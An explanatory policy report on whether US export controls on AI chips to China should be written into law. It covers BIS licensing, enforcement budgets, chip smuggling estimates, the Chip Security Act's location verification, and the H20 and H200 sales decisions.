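# National security think tanks' arguments for writing AI chip export controls into law

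## How AI chip exports are controlled and who is arguing for a law

The United States limits sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China through export controls, which require companies such as Nvidia and AMD to get a government license before shipping certain processors abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, writes and enforces these rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes mostly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act does not name particular chips, so an administration can tighten or loosen the limits on them without a vote in Congress, and the Trump administration has done both since 2025. Codification means writing a control into a statute, so that only Congress can remove it, or so that the executive can relax it only on terms Congress has set.

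Congress is now weighing several measures of this kind. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a July move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill to which members often attach other business. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a set of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report excerpted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned in November over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and the scandal added to the pressure for legislation, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The case for a law predates the scandal, though, and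 much of the evidence for it comes from think tanks.

### Why the chips matter

Developers use AI chips for training and inference, as Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). Training builds a model by running vast amounts of data through it, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. Analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, write in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that training is usually limited by processing speed, the number of calculations a chip can do each second. Inference is usually limited by memory bandwidth, how fast the chip can move data in and out of its memory.

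Developers train leading models on clusters of thousands of chips, so a buyer with slower chips can make up some of the difference by buying more of them. IFP compared Nvidia's H200, the best chip of its Hopper generation, with the B300, from the Blackwell generation that followed. For training with 8-bit numbers, the H200 delivered about 70 percent as much performance per dollar, so a Chinese lab could match an American training cluster by spending roughly 50 percent more. Blackwell chips, unlike Hopper chips, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less exact. If developers come to train that way at scale, IFP puts the H200 at only about 20 percent, and matching the American cluster would cost about five times as much. The harm from selling older chips therefore depends partly on whether labs adopt 4-bit training, which they had not yet decided when IFP was writing in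 December 2025.

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told senators in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that the largest single cluster in March 2025 held more than 200,000 chips, with plans to expand it past a million. At the $25,000 to $60,000 he quotes for a leading chip, a million would cost $25 billion to $60 billion. Allen thinks it "possible, perhaps even likely" that the first million-chip cluster would have been built in China if the Biden administration had not blocked the exports, though nobody can test that claim. He also cites more direct evidence from Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Liang has an obvious reason to stress the harm, since he would like the bans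 lifted, but he also gave a specific estimate, saying that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results.

Some people accept all of this and still want to sell AI chips to China. David Sacks, as the White House's AI czar, argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for the US to leave the market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. IFP had already argued that China cannot make enough chips to meet its own demand, so American sales would add to China's supply and displace few Chinese-made chips.

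### From statute to license

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Khawam counts four comprehensive laws that Congress has passed since 1949 on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress has left the detailed decisions to the executive branch, on the theory that its officials are better able to make fine-grained judgments quickly.

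BIS decides which AI chips to control mainly by their performance. Its main measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip therefore gets the same score if it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. Another measure, performance density, relates that score to the chip's area. According to IFP, the H200 and its predecessor, the H100, exceed the threshold for processing performance almost ten times over. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fall below the limits that applied to China at the time.

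A company may still sell a chip above the control threshold, but it has to apply to BIS for a license. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes the process. BIS screens the application against its watch lists, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review it. Each department recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case moves up through a dispute-resolution process, after which BIS records the final decision. BIS can attach conditions to a license and check on the buyer before it decides or after the goods arrive.

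The other departments do constrain BIS, but less than the procedure suggests. GAO found that BIS keeps information about applications in several classified and unclassified systems and does not give the reviewing departments ready access to all of it. Officials at those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed license conditions they had agreed on without consulting them. BIS answered that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard provisions. The procedure rests on a 1995 executive order and BIS's own regulations, and the executive branch can rewrite both.

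BIS can change what reaches China by moving a performance threshold or by changing its licensing policy, which determines how it judges applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while case-by-case review starts with no presumption against the application. In January 2026 BIS published a rule that moved the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Exporters still needed a license but were much more likely to get one, and BIS made the change without a vote in Congress.

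A later rule can expand or withdraw the exports that an earlier rule allows. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) regard the January rule's cap on shipments to China as a statement of current policy and not a hard constraint, because the administration can change the rule "at any stage" and approve exports above the cap.

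Supporters of codification have to account for the speed this discretion allows. When a manufacturer designs a chip to sit just under a threshold, BIS can lower the threshold within months, while Congress would probably take longer. A law that set only a minimum level of control would avoid some of this difficulty, since BIS could still impose stricter controls by rule. But chips improve every year, and a minimum that makes sense now may not in five years. Whether to codify therefore depends largely on whether it seems worse for an administration to loosen controls too easily or for Congress to fail to update the law.

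### What a law could do

Codification proposals differ widely in how they would limit BIS's discretion. Congress could ban sales of a class of chips to China by ordering BIS to refuse every license. It could require BIS to give notice before approving a license and allow itself time to block the sale, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would for chips like the H200. Or it could require BIS and exporters to take security measures, as the Chip Security Act would. In *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*, the bill's sponsors, led by Huizenga, say they want advanced chips to be able to report their location and companies to report diversions.

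Someone can support one of these kinds of legislation and oppose the others, so it is not very informative to learn that an analyst is "for legislation" without knowing which kind. A requirement that chips report their location would not have stopped the January rule, since the sales that BIS opened up were legal. A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would do little by itself against smugglers, who are already breaking the rules.

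### Who is asking for one

The plainest endorsements of a bill come from outside CNAS, IFP, CSIS and RAND, the four institutions whose research figures most in this debate. Khawam lists two conservative organizations, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and American Compass, among the supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that it had "a rare legislative opportunity" to strengthen the export-control system. The four institutions supply much of the evidence that advocates of a law rely on, but the works considered here mostly address whether the United States should sell the chips, not who should have the power to decide. A person can think the H200 sales a serious mistake and still want the president to keep the authority to allow them.

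Egan, deputy director of CNAS's technology and national security program, and Sanders, a research associate there, judged the January rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. They called for "continued strong AI chip export controls" but did not ask Congress to write those controls into law. As a remedy, CNAS suggested that BIS could require location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. The Chip Security Act would make this measure compulsory. Khawam still cites Egan and Sanders's doubts about verification when setting out the background to the AI OVERWATCH Act.

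Others at CNAS have addressed Congress more directly. After Huang's resignation, Emily Kilcrease and Vivek Chilukuri published a commentary titled *The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress*. The title is at least an appeal for legislators' attention, though it does not show that Kilcrease and Chilukuri support any particular bill.

IFP's main writers on chip exports are Saif Khan and Tim Fist. The institute timed its study of Hopper chips to precede a high-level administration meeting on whether to allow H200 sales. The study's central estimate is that if the United States exported no chips and none were smuggled, it would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would. It also estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would drastically shrink that lead. IFP concluded that American competitiveness depends on the total volume of computing power as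 well as on withholding the newest chips. That is an argument against the sales, and supporters of a statutory ban could use all of the study's numbers, but the study does not propose a statute.

Allen speaks for himself, because CSIS takes no policy positions. In December 2025 he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which could have acted on a request for legislation, but he named no bill and asked for no law. He called the controls the most strategically significant step the government had taken in its AI competition with China, but said their implementation was flawed. He also ranked the controls on chipmaking equipment above those on chips. He advised governments to stop trying to talk China out of self-sufficiency and instead make it "as expensive and complicated as possible". That advice could support either writing the controls into law or having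 BIS write better rules.

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, has contributed to the debate mainly through Lennart Heim. In August 2025, when he was a researcher there, he and Egan wrote RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*. They proposed that American cloud companies keep the chips and sell Chinese customers remote access to them. An American company can cut off a cloud customer at any time, and each renewal is a chance to negotiate, but the company can't take back a chip it has sold. The proposal leaves open whether BIS or Congress should set the policy. A law that banned only chip sales would be compatible with it, but a law that also banned cloud access would rule it out. A very rigid law would also fit poorly, since much of the appeal of renting is the freedom to change terms as circumstances change.

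These four institutions share some people and sources. Egan, of CNAS, co-wrote the RAND article with Heim, and CNAS then posted it on its own site. She and Sanders also used earlier analysis by Heim to work out which chips the January rule covered. Fist, of IFP, co-wrote CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), and Chilukuri gave feedback on the draft. CNAS and IFP both rely on the research firm SemiAnalysis for forecasts of Huawei's chip production. Such overlap is natural in a small field and does not make the findings wrong, but it means that a CNAS paper and a RAND article that agree may not be independent results. That depends on who wrote them and where their numbers came from.

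CNAS credits Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much work on the risks of advanced AI, with supporting the project behind the smuggling paper. The CNAS program described in that paper works on preventing catastrophic AI failures and on "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI development through the hardware it needs. People who hold that idea have a reason besides the rivalry with China to want chips tracked and controlled wherever they go. Nvidia and AMD have an opposing and much larger financial interest in selling the chips.

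## BIS's resources, chip smuggling and the Chip Security Act

When CNAS published its smuggling paper in June 2025, BIS had an annual budget of $191 million and spent about $55 million of it on enforcement. A single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made about $140 million in profit. Think tanks often cite figures like these to argue that BIS cannot enforce the chip rules it already has and that Congress should therefore step in.

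### Money and staff

Congress has since raised BIS's budget, but by less than the agency requested. BIS asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026 in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), though CNAS gives the request as $313 million. Senate appropriators proposed $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025), and BIS received $235 million.

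BIS has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full amount. The Senate version, released on November 12, would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026). The two chambers still have to agree on a figure. The stopgap Congress passed in September funds the government only through December 11 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026).

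BIS's 2027 request would add 408 positions. The agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669 and the licensing side would gain 38 technical posts (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports 1,077 additional employees, but that is the total BIS would have. Kessler also put the enforcement unit's fiscal 2026 budget at $122 million, more than twice the CNAS figure for 2024, though the two may count different costs.

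Allen told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that BIS's budget had fallen, after inflation, since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*. This looks doubtful, because BIS's funding rose 17 percent, somewhat more than prices, from $163.1 million in fiscal 2022 (including a one-time $22.1 million for work related to Ukraine) to $191 million in fiscal 2025. The budget did fall after inflation in fiscal 2025, when it stayed flat in dollar terms. Over a longer period, GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, a rise of 52 percent after inflation.

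GAO's staffing figures are better evidence that BIS's resources are strained. BIS gained 182 positions between 2013 and 2024, but 104 of them went to a new office that protects American communications and technology supply chains, which is separate from export controls. The licensing side had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while license applications rose 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. Enforcement grew more, from 171 positions to 247.

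It is hard to say how many people BIS needs. Kessler thinks the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". GAO found that BIS had not made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016 and did not share the model behind its staffing estimates. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a plan, but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not intend to respond further.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that fines would cover the cost of more agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, by Kessler's count, which is more than its budget. But the big settlements he lists involved chipmaking equipment, chip design software, microelectronics and automotive software, and the companies that paid were established firms within BIS's reach. BIS would find it much harder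 to collect from someone smuggling AI chips through a foreign shell company.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China. In the CNAS paper, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist worked from what journalists and the authorities had found. News outlets had reported single deals of up to 4,800 chips, and Singapore had arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, though they think some were probably fake.

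Grunewald and Fist then modeled two smuggling routes into China. In the first, many small vendors resell chips that shell companies have bought abroad. In the second, a few front companies pose as cloud providers and pass on part of much larger orders. They assigned a range to each unknown quantity and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the total. The median result for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, and the plausible totals ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

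A simplified version of the vendor route shows why the range is so wide. Appendix A of the paper gives 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The extremes are:

38 vendors × 17 chips × 12 months = 7,752 chips

150 vendors × 1,000 chips × 12 months = 1,800,000 chips

For quantities this uncertain, the geometric mean is a reasonable middle value. It gives about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, or 117,000 chips a year, which is close to the published median. The ordinary midpoints of the same ranges would give more than 570,000. (The full simulation also includes a one-in-five chance that the cloud route was in use as well.)

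Most of this uncertainty comes from how many chips each vendor sells. Grunewald and Fist put the average in news reports at about 200 chips per vendor a year. That is 17 a month, the bottom of their range, and 75 vendors selling at that rate would sell only about 15,000 chips a year. They have reasons to estimate more, since some deals involved thousands of chips and the most professional smugglers may have escaped notice. But they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, and that their method focuses on how smuggling could succeed and probably understates the difficulties. In October 2023 they had given even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their central estimate grew about elevenfold after the news reports came in.

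The research group Epoch AI has since published a larger estimate than CNAS's. *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a single Blackwell chip counts as more than one. Much of the gap between Epoch's estimate and CNAS's comes from this unit and the extra year. Epoch's estimate for 2024 alone, counted in chips, is 169,000.

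That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch blended two estimates and one of them reuses the CNAS ranges for vendors and for chips per vendor. The other estimate starts from alleged diversions and missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the remaining 50,000 are in China.

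Epoch's analysts also had to guess what share of smuggling has been uncovered. They used 25 percent as a central value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Even the low end of their estimate of total smuggling would be a serious failure of enforcement. But Congress can't determine from either model whether smugglers supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power or more than half.

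### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that senators are considering for the defense bill, is aimed at this smuggling. The version introduced in May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Commerce and the Defense Department would then study stronger safeguards, such as tamper resistance. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or interfered with it.

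The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version on March 26, 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, by the count in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the new text and compares it with the old:

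| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Exporters must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Study of stronger mechanisms is due | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them, within two years of the study |

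The definition of a security mechanism matters more than the dates. In the committee's version, a mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Commerce decides which kind is enough, so an exporter could comply without its chips ever reporting their location if Commerce accepted inspections.

Commerce has considerable discretion elsewhere in the text too. The secretary must consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, but makes the decision alone. The mechanism must allow reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible at the time. Commerce may keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but does not have to. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment, or ever. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background,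 wants Commerce to act well before these deadlines, which it could do because they are upper limits.

### How a chip could prove where it is

Grunewald and Fist think the most promising form of location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, called a ping, and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 2,000 kilometers in total, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the limit would be only 1,500 kilometers.

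A slow response proves much less, because a chip in Singapore on a congested network might take 40 milliseconds to respond, and so might a chip 4,000 kilometers away. The check can therefore show that a chip is outside China but not that it is inside, and it is reliable only if there are servers fairly close to where owners keep their chips. Grunewald and Fist propose setting up such servers outside China and asking owners to prove only roughly where their chips are, without giving the manufacturer access to any other data.

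### Objections from chipmakers and CSIS

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account does fit the technical proposal, though, which requires a firmware update and some servers but no new chip.

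CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary on the May 2025 version of the bill, raises more specific doubts. It says China could fake a chip's location by rerouting or delaying its signals. Delay alone makes a chip look farther from the server, so it cannot make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore. Confirming that the response to the server came from the right chip is harder, and CSIS points out that the bill does not specify how to verify location once someone has compromised the chip's security.

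CSIS also warns about false alarms. A chip may fail to answer a ping for innocent reasons, because some data centers have no outside internet connection and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. The committee's version partly addresses this by letting Commerce accept inspections where pings won't work and by requiring its reporting rule to account for the time companies need to check or repair a mechanism.

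The commentary's own numbers weaken the complaint about cost. It estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, while designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. CSIS's objection about time is stronger if Commerce asks for new hardware. A major design change typically takes two to three years, so even the committee's one-year deadline would be too short.

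Foreign customers may also distrust chips that report to an American company or agency, and CSIS thinks some would look to suppliers in Europe or Israel. It cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device with built-in government access, which drove buyers toward foreign alternatives. It also cites July 2025, when Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any. No tracking law was in force, so Beijing can raise the suspicion without a mandate, but a mandate would make it harder to deny. In the short run most buyers would have few alternatives, since CNAS estimates that Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, but over a decade the worry seems reasonable.

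A chip's location also doesn't show how it is being used. A processor in Singapore could be running work for an American university or a Chinese military contractor. CSIS would rather give BIS more investigators and better data, and have the government's standards agency test location-verification technology before it is required.

### From weak enforcement to a new law

If BIS has too few people, the obvious remedy is for Congress to appropriate money to hire more. A tracking mandate would add no staff, but it would give BIS rules to write, a study to run and a stream of reports to read. Kessler said in July that his enforcement officials already had more cases and leads than they could handle. Without new staff, many of those reports might go unread.

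BIS also already has much of the power it needs. Allen told the House subcommittee that the executive branch had "really good authorities" over advanced chips and should use them better. Grunewald and Fist drafted a regulation that would require owners to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled chips changed hands or moved abroad in a three-month period. They believe BIS could adopt the regulation with its current budget and legal powers, and could use the ordinary licensing process to make regular location checks a condition of importing chips. They describe the Chip Security Act without endorsing it.

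The think tanks also ask Congress to increase BIS's budget, authorize rewards for whistleblowers, and let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty. Their model is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their tips produce. The evidence on enforcement supports the whistleblower and lawsuit proposals more directly than it supports a statutory limit on chip sales, because both would bring BIS information it cannot gather itself.

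The best reply for a mandate is that it moves work from BIS to the exporters, who know their customers and have far more money; Nvidia alone earned about $30 billion in fiscal 2024. An automatic check could also spare an inspector a trip, and a report that a batch of chips has stopped responding to checks is a better lead than most. A mandate could therefore let the same number of agents do more, though someone would still have to follow up on the reports.

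Supporters can also argue that a mandate would last, because repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress, while BIS can introduce location checks by rule and later drop them with little notice. The committee's version would give less protection against such a reversal, though, because it leaves Commerce to decide how much to require. Commerce would have to require something, but it could settle for periodic inspections, conclude that little else was practicable and never adopt the stronger mechanisms, so an administration that preferred weak enforcement could probably have it without breaking the law.

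## The H20 and H200 reversals

An administration can also let chips into China openly, by licensing the sales. Without a vote in Congress, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, agreed in July to allow them again, and said in December that it would also allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip.

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its chip limits in October 2023. IFP estimates that Nvidia produced about a million of the chips in 2024 and 460,000 in 2025. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip in China, which halted sales. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from their licensed sales in China. The deal was legally questionable because the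 Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The July reversal seems to have had little effect on supply. By December, according to IFP, the administration had approved only limited quantities of H20s, and Chinese regulators had banned imports of the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives.

The H20 is slow at calculation but moves data quickly, so it could meet BIS's limits on processing performance and still, by IFP's account, be highly competitive per dollar for some kinds of inference. In August, a few weeks after the H20 reversal, Egan and Heim proposed renting chips to Chinese customers. By December, less than five months after the reversal, IFP was using the limited H20 licenses as a baseline to show how large a departure H200 sales would be.

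### The H200 decision

In November 2025 President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. IFP had estimated that aggressive B30A exports would give China slightly more computing power from 2026 chips than the United States would have. IFP published its study of the older Hopper chips on December 7. The next day Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee, as JD Supra recounts. IFP calls the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20, though the processing speeds in its appendix work out to nearly seven times.

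The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* on January 13, 2026. The rule applies to the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips that were already on sale in the United States. The upper limit is a total processing performance of 21,000. An H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia's B300 scores at least 36,000, so it stays under the old policy.

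On January 14 Trump proclaimed a 25 percent tariff on imports of the H200 and MI325X. The import tariff works as a charge on exports to China because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and the rule eases review only for chips that leave from the United States. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, where a laboratory tests them and the government collects the tariff. CNAS thinks this route might get around the constitutional ban on export taxes.

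### How much computing power the sales could add

IFP and CNAS both tried to estimate what H200 sales would do for China, but they asked different questions. IFP looked at sales with no limit on quantity. It ran nine scenarios, in which Chinese buyers spent as much as they would have on Blackwell chips and got 70 percent of the computing power, with up to $15 billion in help from their government. The results depend on whether American companies adopt 4-bit calculation:

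| US computing power from 2026 chips, as a multiple of China's | No exports or smuggling | Unrestricted H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips used for 8-bit work | 21 | 1.3 to 4.0 |
| Blackwell chips used for 4-bit work | 49 | 2.1 to 6.7 |

(The study's summary gives 1.2 as the lowest multiple, while its main text gives 1.3.)

The American lead would fall drastically even at the top of these ranges, but H200 sales account for only part of the fall. The scenarios with those sales also include some smuggling of Blackwell chips into China, while the figures of 21 and 49 assume no smuggling. A fairer comparison would include smuggling in both cases, which would make the initial American lead smaller.

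CNAS asked how much the January rule would allow. The rule caps shipments of each chip to China at 50 percent of the number already bought for use in the United States. Egan and Sanders estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in all, and that 85 percent had gone to American customers:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.50 = 850,000 H200s for China

AMD's sales of the MI325X, estimated at the equivalent of 97,000 H200s, add about 41,000 by the same steps, bringing the total to about 890,000. CNAS estimates that the total would reach 2.3 million H200-equivalents if the administration also licensed every weaker chip that the rule covers, such as the H100.

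For comparison, CNAS put China's own output in 2026 at 390,000 H200-equivalents, which is the average of two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 of its Ascend 910C chips. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer chip, the 910D, which CNAS treats as equal to an H100 in processing power. IFP rates the H200 about 32 percent faster than the 910C, and that ratio reproduces the CNAS figure:

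SemiAnalysis: 300,000 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 227,000

Bloomberg: 600,000 ÷ 1.32 + 100,000 ≈ 555,000

Average ≈ 391,000

CNAS concluded that the cap would let China buy more than twice what its factories were likely to produce. The cap is almost four times Chinese output under SemiAnalysis's forecast and 1.6 times under Bloomberg's. CNAS also warned that China could produce considerably more if it solved its shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor.

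The American inputs are uncertain too. Egan and Sanders inferred the two million H200s from an estimate of 4.3 million Hopper chips sold, based on when the H200 went on sale. IFP counts only about 3.6 million Hoppers, excluding the H20. If the true number of H200s were half a million lower, the cap would fall by about 210,000 chips. The 85 percent is the American share of the world's AI computing power outside China in early 2025, and Egan and Sanders assume that H200 sales followed the same pattern. These uncertainties seem unlikely to change the conclusion that the allowance was large. CNAS compares the allowance to nearly all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

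### The safeguards in the January rule

CNAS's reasons for calling the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable differ from one condition to the next.

Exporters must certify that military-linked and blacklisted organizations will not get access to the chips. CNAS doubts that an exporter can know this, because a buyer can pass the chips on once they are in China. Huawei probably used Sophgo as a front company to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC, and researchers discovered this only in late 2024. Location verification might show that chips had moved, but the distinction between civilian and military users is itself unclear. CNAS cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of organizations that had won more than one AI contract from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters of them were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

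The exporter must also describe how its Chinese customer screens the people who use the chips remotely. A military laboratory could rent time on an H200 in an Alibaba data center. The rule relies on companies like Alibaba to detect and report such users. CNAS calls that unrealistic because Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services.

Third-party testing is easier to enforce because it happens in an American laboratory before export. CNAS describes no way to evade it. But the test confirms only that the chip performs as the license application says, so it doesn't help identify who uses the chip later.

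Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. The H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and advanced packaging as Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive had said that its most advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. SK Hynix, which controls roughly 60 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, had sold out through 2026. CNAS doubts that any exporter could honestly sign the certificate under these conditions. CNAS would put the burden of proof on the exporter, and it points out that the rule does not cover delays to customers in allied countries.

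Most of these problems would remain if Congress wrote the same conditions into a statute. Alibaba would be no more willing to report a military customer, and factory capacity would be just as limited. The CNAS analysis is a better argument for refusing the sales than for codifying BIS's conditions for allowing them.

### What has reached China

Beijing blocked most of the sales Washington had allowed. CNAS writes that by mid-January Chinese customs officials had reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and that the government had told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Beijing published no formal ban, which left it free to let some chips in later.

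BIS kept approving licenses. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under ECRA to release the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Department of War has designated as Chinese military companies. That designation does not by itself bar exports, but the approvals suggest that BIS reads the rule's military restriction narrowly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's (2026)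 summary of that report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

The total approved is close to the 890,000 that CNAS had calculated, but partly by coincidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that at least 225,000 of the approved chips are AMD's, while CNAS had expected the cap to leave room for the equivalent of only about 41,000 H200s from AMD. Perhaps AMD had sold more MI325Xs in the United States than CNAS thought, or some of the licenses cover weaker AMD chips. BIS may also have approved more than the cap lets AMD ship.

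The records list the approved chips as unshipped as of May 11. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

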